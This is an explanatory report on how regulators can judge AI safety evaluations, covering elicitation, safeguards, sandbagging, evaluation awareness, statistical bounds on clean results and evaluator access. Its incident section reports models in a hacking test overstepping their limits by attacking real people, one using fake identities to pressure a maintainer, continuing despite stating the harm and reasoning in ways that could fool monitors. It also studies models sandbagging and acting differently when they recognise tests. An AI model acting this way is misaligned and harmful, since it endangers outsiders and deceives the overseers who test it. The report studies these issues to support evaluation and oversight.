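On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for the model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic measured 0.24 for its next model, Sonnet 3.7, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and some of the gap may come from differences other than skill at elicitation. But Anthropic relied on such tests for its safety claim that Sonnet 3.7 could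 not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* questions that claim because of the weak elicitation.

Meta's case is more extreme. Other researchers repeated some of its hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the model's performance rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta was still right that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests could not support that conclusion.

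Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. Without improving the elicitation, it then recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman prefers the higher figure because users can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. Anthropic once had a similar plan to count a task as passed after one success in ten tries, reasoning that somebody could probably improve a 10% success rate a great deal. Allowing several attempts makes sense for computer code, which a user can run to see whether it works. The case for it is weaker for laboratory advice, because a novice may not be able to tell which of ten answers is correct.

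The examples of poor elicitation show that companies can underestimate a model by enough to reverse a verdict. Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked, so they don't show how often companies underestimate their models.

The same problem has appeared in 2026, mostly because evaluators limit computing budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, found that models succeed at hacking tasks more often when evaluators give them larger budgets. In a later post, *More compute, more capability*, AISI reported that raising the usual caps changes how hard a task agents can solve and how fast AI seems to be improving. A regulator could ask for each score at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has established only a minimum for the model's ability.

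A model's score also still depends on its scaffold, so a developer that tries only one scaffold can't know whether another would take the model over a threshold. When Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a program, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, above the task's 100-fold threshold. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's safety report on the LessWrong forum, adds that Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

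A score can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a mistake in the test set-up gets credit for a skill it may not have. Assessors therefore need to read some transcripts of successful attempts as well as failed ones.

### Results with and without safeguards

Most released models have safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. Evaluators can test a model with these safeguards to measure how well they work, or without them to measure what the model could do for someone who got around them.

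In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI showed why a regulator needs both. They gave four models multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous chemistry, worded mildly enough not to trigger the safety filters. They then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

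| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | Below 15% |

A regulator needs both columns to see that GPT-4o is the one model that combines high knowledge with weak refusals, which Bowen and colleagues call a serious safety concern. A regulator who looked only at knowledge would put o1 in the same class as GPT-4o, rather than with the two less knowledgeable models that it resembles in compliance. Bowen and colleagues consider o1 suitable for release through a service that OpenAI controls, as long as nobody steals its weights. If someone stole them and removed the safeguards, o1's low figure in the last column would offer no protection.

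The study illustrates a method but is weak evidence about the four models. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute. They chose their limits, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, only as examples. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, and a model that complies with a request may still give bad advice.

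Most companies reported results with safeguards or without them, but not both. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude that rarely refuse, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards matters most, because users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. For a model available only through the company's own service, the result with safeguards matters more, because the company can watch for misuse and repair a weak filter. The regulator should still see the result without safeguards, since it shows how much the model's safety depends on the filter.

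Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, urged the European Commission to make clear that its testers may have access to a model both with and without its safeguards. Developers have reason to be careful about granting this access, because a model without safeguards can do damage even when government testers are using it.

### Models that recognise a test

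*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model may recognise a test and still perform at full strength, so evidence of awareness is not evidence of sandbagging.

A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly spoils tests of behaviour. If a model avoids harmful actions whenever it recognises a test, a dangerous model will pass as reliably as a harmless one, and the regulator learns nothing from the pass. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests this way, using software that detected the test and reduced emissions. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, spoils tests of ability, because a model that could take over the practice server but fails on purpose gets the same score as one that can't.

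Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in three main ways, which can give very different figures. They can search its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, for remarks about being tested. They can ask it afterwards what the exercise was for. Or they can look for signs of suspicion in its internal activity, which may be present even when the model writes nothing about it.

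Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used the first two on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The AISI researchers put the model through simulated hacking exercises that were really tests of its behaviour. In 2% of runs, its chain of thought included the possibility that its behaviour was being tested. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercises were for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the 2% could easily be too low, since a chain of thought doesn't include everything that affects a model's actions.

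The third method gave a higher figure for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, than its written remarks would suggest. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports internal signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. Written remarks about testing were about 30% more common than with Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of that increase to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them, so it may not reflect a rise in awareness. Any rate in a safety file is hard to interpret unless the developer explains how it was measured and on which tests.

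Making tests more realistic helps, but models are good at noticing clues. In April 2026 AISI described an agent it had placed in a closed test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of a staff member and worked out a timeline of some of the organisation's research.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Apollo could not produce meaningful results because the model was too aware that it was being tested. This is a clear case of insufficient evidence, and the paper criticises Anthropic for treating it as a procedural footnote.

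### How developers look for sandbagging

To check Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests of dangerous abilities. The transcripts came from the finished model, two versions saved during training, and a version trained only to be helpful. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher read every one it flagged. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the procedure in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's *system card* (the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model).

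Anthropic also looked for tests where scores fell sharply between earlier and later versions of the model. Models normally improve during training, so a sudden drop could mean that the model still has the skill but has stopped using it. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging with either check, but conceded that subtle sandbagging that left no trace in the written reasoning "could easily go undetected".

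Later system cards contain similar findings. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and found no sandbagging, and it reported the same for Mythos 5.1. This is reassuring about ordinary work but less useful for judging a weapons test, because a model that underperformed only on such tests would look normal the rest of the time.

Outside evaluators are often worse placed than the developer to check whether a model was tested at full strength. METR described its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging by the model", and Uuk argues that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Better access might not be enough, because researchers also have to find out whether their detection methods work. In late 2025, AISI published an exercise that tested ten such methods.

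No published finding establishes that a leading model has deliberately failed a dangerous-capability test to get approval. A regulator shouldn't presume that a low score is deliberate, since most low scores probably have more ordinary causes. But a report of no sandbagging is only as reliable as the search behind it, so the file should describe that search.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI ran a routine test of hacking skill. Seven models had to find a protected piece of data on simulated networks, and AISI ran the challenge 122 times. To draw out the models' full ability, the testers gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

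In ten of the runs, the models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that it was narrowly avoided in several cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

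The test conditions contributed to the attacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary before. But Mythos 5 also attacked in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI would not estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, since ordinary customers can't use the model in this configuration.

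A fixed test would have recorded only whether each model found the data. The most important result of those 122 runs was in the transcripts and network traffic, and AISI discovered it because its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system.

The incident also casts doubt on an earlier comparison. In its June system card, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of *alignment*, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. But when AISI later tested both models in situations like the July incident, they behaved very differently.

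### What the replays showed

Mythos 5 may have attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise. It referred to its targets as "personas" during the original run. If it did make that mistake, the incident would be mainly a failure of AISI's test design. Järviniemi and colleagues checked this explanation by replaying the run, without an internet connection, from just before the model submitted the malicious code.

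An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its progress and continues from that summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some replays they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

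The answers improved as the researchers added information. After about four additions, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the permitted scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 replays.

This is a warning to regulators about tests that ask a model what it would do or whether an action is harmful. Mythos 5 would have done well on such a test but did the opposite in practice. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of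 a gap in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning". When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the person was simulated. For example, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. All the clearly invalid arguments they found were for the person being simulated. Such reasoning could mislead a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent, because it makes an attack look like part of the exercise.

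Much of the evidence consists of the models' own statements, which nobody can fully verify, and the replays were themselves simulations. The researchers lacked details of how the companies had trained the models, so their explanation for the behaviour remains a hypothesis.

### Two zeros that mean different things

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also looked at the reasons the models gave when they stopped short of doing so.

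| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
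| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Only the last two models would pass a fixed test that allowed no attacks. One of them, GPT-5.5, stopped mainly because it ran into obstacles, and it was among the models that attacked frequently in the replays, which began with an attack already under way. It may have scored zero only because it lacked the skill to get that far, as may have happened with Llama 3.1 8B on AgentHarm. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked more often.

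Opus 5.5 is harder to judge. It gave better reasons for stopping and did not attack in the replays. But the newer Anthropic models recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and in the replays this awareness generally led models not to attack. The improvement could therefore come from better training or from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which it was. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

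GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem, that the 32% could be too high. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats the exercise as fiction might attack more readily than it would in real life. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even when a model has called its surroundings a simulation. Mythos 5 had used the same justification in July, when its target was real.

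A regulator could ask developers to report separately the runs in which a model gave no sign of recognising the test. A low attack rate in those runs would be more convincing than a low rate overall, although it could still be misleading if the model recognised the test without showing it. If a model comments on the test in nearly every run, too few other runs may be left to calculate a useful rate, and the developer would need a more realistic test before claiming that the model behaves well.

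## Calculating how much a clean test result proves

A developer may test for the right danger, at full strength and under realistic conditions, and see no failures. How much that result proves depends mainly on the number of separate trials. A short calculation shows how much, and the answer is often less reassuring than "no harmful replies" sounds.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose a model replies harmfully to a share $p$ of some kind of request. It gets through one test request safely with probability $1-p$, through two with probability $(1-p)^2$, and through $n$ independent requests with probability

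$$(1-p)^n$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight public test sets, including AdvBench, which contains 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in every 1,000 such requests has a $0.999^{520}$, or about 59%, chance of answering all 520 without a harmful reply. After release, it would give about 1,000 harmful replies per million such requests.

The same formula shows which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. Setting the chance of a clean sheet to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

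$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 520 prompts this is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 520 less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 0.57% the 95% upper bound. It doesn't mean the model is 95% likely to be below that rate, because that probability also depends on what people knew before the test.

Medical researchers have used this bound for decades. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for early trials with few patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance calls for drug safety specialists to use $3/n$, the "rule of three", for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

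| True rate of harmful replies | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to rule the rate out at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

A clean run on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. The largest of Kaur's eight test sets has 2,100 prompts. Developers can write more, but someone has to grade the replies, and a person grading one a minute would need 5,000 hours to grade 300,000. An automatic grader is faster but makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of harmful replies, a clean result on 520 prompts supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.72% instead of 0.57%.

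### Prompts that resemble one another

The formula assumes that each prompt is a separate trial, but many test sets contain groups of similar prompts, such as ten rewordings of a request for a fraudulent email. A model that refuses the first will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine add little information.

Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of 10. The within-family correlation, $\rho$, is 0 if results within a family are unrelated and 1 if all ten prompts always give the same result. For families of size $m$, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by

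$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 520 prompts count as roughly 95 and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 3%. Dividing this way is a shortcut, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly. The beta-binomial model, a common way to do this, gives a bound of about 2%, so the clean result still proves much less than it would if the 520 prompts were independent.

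A test with no failures gives no information about whether similar prompts tend to fail together. The developer has to estimate that correlation from other data, such as results from an older model that sometimes failed, or assume a cautious value. In the worst case, each family of prompts counts as one trial, and the bound is 5.6%.

Ordinary error bars don't help when a test finds no failures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error when scores within a group vary together. This works for many benchmarks, but when all the scores are identical, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated groups of questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the grouping contained the true value as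 often as they should at every sample size.

Developers' reports often leave out what an assessor needs for this correction. Anthropic's report on its 2023 model Claude 2 stated that four of 328 test prompts had led to a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts rather than individual replies. As Kaur points out, users receive replies, and nobody can work out the rate per reply from the published figures. Kaur reviewed nine such reports from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

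### Luck near a threshold

Chance matters just as much when a rule allows some failures up to a limit. To pass on the practice server, a model must succeed in fewer than 20 of 100 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 25%, which is over the limit, will still score below 20 about 10% of the time. Model B's score of 19 is consistent with any true rate from about 12% to 28%, so its true rate could be on either side of the limit. Model A's score of 5 is consistent with true rates from about 2% to 11%, so its pass is reliable. On a larger test, such as the 1,000 questions used for China's 90% pass mark, chance usually moves the score by less than two percentage points either way.

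Now suppose the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best result. The chance that the 25% model passes at least once is

$$1-(1-0.10)^5 \approx 0.41$$

or about 41%, although every figure the developer reports is true. If the regulator pools all five runs instead, the model has 500 attempts and gets below the 20% limit less than 0.5% of the time.

Scores on real tests of AI agents vary enough for this to matter. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at the setting that is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely output.

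Selective reporting also happens between versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few companies could privately test many versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best. Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). Closely related versions tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them give a developer fewer chances to get lucky than 27 independent tries would. The 41% figure likewise assumes an ideal case of fully independent runs. But an outsider can't correct for repeated tries without knowing how many there were, so a regulator needs the number of runs as well as the score.

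More runs remove only one source of chance error. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Repeated runs can measure accuracy on the benchmark to any desired precision, but accuracy on all similar questions has a wider margin of error because a different selection of questions might have been easier or harder. NIST found that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on all similar questions. Regulators usually care about the broader measure, since users will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

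Comparing two models' harm rates takes more trials than setting a bound on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance of detecting the same drop is about 23%.

### When a clean sheet outweighs a failure

The upper bound tells a regulator which failure rates are implausible. Kaur asks how far a test result should change somebody's mind. The method compares two hypotheses, one in which the model has an unacceptable harm rate $p_u$ and another in which it has an acceptable rate $p_s$. A clean sheet multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by

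$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

and a single harmful reply in $n$ trials multiplies them by

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

A result of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a smaller number favours the acceptable model, and a larger one favours the unacceptable model. For 520 prompts, and an acceptable rate that is half the unacceptable one, the formulas give:

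| Unacceptable rate | Clean sheet multiplies the odds by | One harmful reply multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A regulator who initially thinks the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability that the model is unacceptable to about 7% after a clean result in the first row, but only to 44% in the third. Assuming a safer alternative would hardly strengthen the evidence. Even if the only alternative to a failure rate of one in 1,000 were a model that never fails, a clean result would multiply the odds that the model is unacceptable by 0.59.

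The clean result shifts the odds more than one harmful reply does when the unacceptable rate is above about 0.13%. Kaur uses this result against critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and it is a fair answer for common harms. But the word "outweighs" can mislead, because the two results favour different hypotheses only when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%. In the first row, both favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% rate should have failed about five times and one failure is fewer than expected.

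The comparison also applies only to how often a model fails. One confirmed example is enough to show that a model can give working instructions for a nerve agent, but a test of any practical size with no failures is only weak evidence that it can't.

Kaur then uses the relative harm of the two errors to work out how strong the evidence has to be. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unacceptable model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, should approve only if the test multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, about 9,200 if it is 0.1% and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%. These are roughly three times the numbers for the 95% bound, partly because the test has to distinguish the unacceptable model from one that is only twice as safe. The factor of 100 is a value judgement,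 but Kaur's method at least requires the regulator to state it.

Skilled testers can get the same strength of evidence from far fewer trials. For example, a red-teaming campaign might succeed against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall ninefold, as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at an unacceptable rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds very little. Even five such failures would lower them less than one failure of the first campaign. These success rates are invented. Real ones are hard to obtain because the testers would have to try their methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability and on models known to be acceptable.

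A tester who sends 100 requests, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. Counting it as 100 trials would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

### Certifying a model by random sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a full certification procedure, modelled on aviation. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. A tester then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure probability under those conditions. The system gets a certificate only if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

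The paper illustrates this with a car's automatic braking system. The tester takes a picture of a pedestrian and makes many random variations of it, for example by adding glare. For each variation, the tester records how confident the system is in the wrong answer it favours most. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical adjustment, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose the wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

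The procedure has the advantage of separating the value judgement from the measurement, and it requires the authority to publish its limit beforehand. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test without seeing its weights. The bell curve also lets the tester estimate how likely failures are when they are too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate depends on the curve being right at its far end, where the tester has no data.

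The braking example is only an illustration, with no results from a real car, so it doesn't show that the procedure works at its limit of one failure in a billion hours. Supporting a failure probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence by counting clean trials would take about 4.6 billion trials. The paper's margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form would require over two billion billion pictures, even if every one gave a perfect result.

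The method is harder to apply to language models. In the paper's tests on sentences with single characters changed to imitate typing errors, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still close. In one case the estimate was 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. But that gap of 0.17 percentage points is 170 times as large as a limit of one in 100,000. The paper suggests testing narrower kinds of variation that do fit the curve, such as replacing words with similar ones, and leaving the rest uncertified.

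### Attackers, new uses and rare failures

*Bounding the Black Box* treats failures as random events and so excludes deliberate attackers. Kaur's method can cover them through red-teaming campaigns, but only if the testers know how often such campaigns succeed.

Attackers can repeat a request or reword it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When they took only the most likely reply, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. They also had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%,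 a risk that a clean result on the original wording would not have revealed to a regulator.

The bound also fails when users' requests differ from those in the test, even if nobody means harm. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot requests and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real ones. A test meant to imitate attackers doesn't need to resemble ordinary requests, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with. Under *Bounding the Black Box*, a certificate becomes invalid as soon as real conditions move outside the tested range, so someone has to keep monitoring those conditions.

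The third difficulty is that catastrophic failures may be too rare to sample. Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials. If the suspected harm rate is below about one in 70,000, a result with no failures in that many trials can't even halve the odds that the model has that rate. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons is that rare, because nobody has good figures, but recommends that developers who suspect it is say so and rely on other evidence instead of enlarging the benchmark.

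Researchers have found ways to use a small sample to estimate risks across many more requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful reply, then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but a factor of ten can easily decide whether a model is acceptable. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

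Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, then gave each of those replies less weight according to how much likelier the alteration had made it. This let them estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples per request. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful replies to a single prompt and added up their exact probabilities. The true harm rate is at least that sum, so the method can prove that a model exceeds a limit, but not that it stays within one, because the search may have missed other harmful replies.

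### Evidence for failures too rare to count

When a developer can't run enough trials to support a claim, it can sometimes split the claim into parts it can test. Suppose harmful replies must reach users less than once in 100,000 requests. Testing this directly takes about 300,000 clean trials. But if the model replies harmfully less than once in 1,000 requests, and a separate filter misses fewer than one in 100 of those replies, the combined rate is below one in 100,000. Testing the first claim takes 2,995 trials without a harmful reply, and testing the second takes 299 harmful replies, all blocked by the filter. The chance that both bounds hold is at least 90%.

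This saving of 99% depends on the filter catching the model's real harmful replies as reliably as it catches the ones in the test. If a coded request gets past the model's training and produces a coded reply that the filter can't read, both safeguards fail together, and multiplying their failure rates gives a far too optimistic answer. To settle whether this can happen, the developer needs an argument about how the safeguards work and red-teamers who try to defeat both at once, since more random prompts won't settle it.

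For the most severe harms, evidence that the model lacks the ability is more useful than evidence that it usually refuses. If experts with good tools can't get useful weapons advice from a version without safeguards, the released version's refusal rate matters less. The experts' failure is convincing only if the same methods have worked on a model that does have the ability, and if the tested model isn't underperforming on purpose.

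Monitoring after release can supply millions of trials from real use, and Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to warn when a model is getting close to a harmful behaviour. This works for harms that people can notice and reverse, such as bad advice that a later version corrects, but not for an epidemic. Kaur would like to calculate the strength of other kinds of evidence, including studies of a model's internal workings and trials of how much it helps people with a dangerous task, but nobody has yet done so. For now, a regulator has to judge how much to rely on that evidence.

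### What stricter limits cost

A stricter limit also leads to more wrongful rejections. Suppose a model must be tested on enough prompts to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, and is rejected if it gives a single harmful reply. A model whose rate of harmful replies is a tenth of the limit will still fail about 26% of the time, and one at half the limit will fail about 78% of the time.

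A model that gives one harmful reply in 100,000 requests has a 3% chance of being refused approval if the limit is one in 1,000. The chance rises to 26% if the regulator tightens the limit to one in 10,000, and to 78% at one in 50,000, even though the model meets all three limits. Applying the rule to several dangers also raises the chance of refusal. A model that is ten times safer than the limit on each of ten unrelated dangers will fail at least one of the ten tests 95% of the time.

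Cautious formulas increase the number of trials needed. With Hoeffding's inequality, a tester needs about 1.5 million clean trials to support a limit of one in 1,000, compared with 2,995 under the exact formula. *Bounding the Black Box* concedes that developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough but can't be certified. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem, because the rule of three can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

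A regulator can reduce wrongful refusals without loosening the limit by allowing a few failures in a larger test. For a limit of one in 1,000, up to three harmful replies in about 7,750 prompts gives the same 95% confidence as no harmful replies in 2,995. The model that is ten times safer than the limit then fails less than 1% of the time instead of 26%, although one that is twice as safe as the limit still fails about 54% of the time. The regulator has to fix the number of prompts and the number of allowed failures before the test starts, or a developer could keep adding prompts until the result looked good.

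That trade makes sense for offensive jokes or poor medical advice, where a few more failures in a test do little damage. But if one of the three replies contained working instructions for a nerve agent, a regulator could hardly approve the model just because its failure rate was within the limit.

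## Getting information that only the developer holds

The calculations so far assume that the developer's figures can be trusted. When a developer reports 3,000 prompts without a harmful reply, the 95% bound holds only if it ran the test once, on the version it is about to release, and left out no awkward prompts. The developer knows whether it met these conditions, but the regulator knows only what the developer submitted. The developer also knows what was in the training data, how earlier versions behaved, which tests it abandoned and which of its staff had doubts about the release.

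A file can be misleading even if everybody is honest. Suppose a model gets into the practice server in 30 of 100 attempts when an engineer uses an unusual scaffold, but in only 12 of 100 in the official test, which uses the standard scaffold. If the team considers the engineer's run a side experiment, the file will include only the official result, and the model will pass. An outsider could discover the higher rate only by reading the internal records or by having the time and access to build a similar scaffold.

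Developers sometimes volunteer their doubts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) disclosed that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had switched on extra safeguards anyway. A regulator can't count on such openness, because a company has more to lose by disclosing more serious doubts.

### Three levels of access to a model

An outside evaluator needs access to the model, information about it and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these into three access levels. *Black-box* access lets evaluators send requests and read the replies, sometimes with the chain of thought, but not look inside the model. *Grey-box* access lets them see part of the model's internal activity and train the model on their own data. *White-box*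 access lets them see and change all of its internal activity.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can find | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including earlier versions, a version that rarely refuses and the option to turn filters off; basic facts about training and internal tests | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards; whether a failure was really a refusal | Least security risk, though someone could misuse the version that rarely refuses; staff to support the evaluators |
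| AL2 | Grey-box access; details of how the developer ran its own tests | Hidden abilities that further training brings out; weak points in the filters; more accurate failure rates | Evaluators could work out the model's size and design, or leak ways round the safeguards; more staff time for precautions |
| AL3 | White-box access; full internal reports, test transcripts and details of the training data | Dangerous abilities or behaviour that testing from outside misses entirely; possibly sandbagging | Greatest risk that somebody reconstructs parts of the model or leaks trade secrets; longest supervision |

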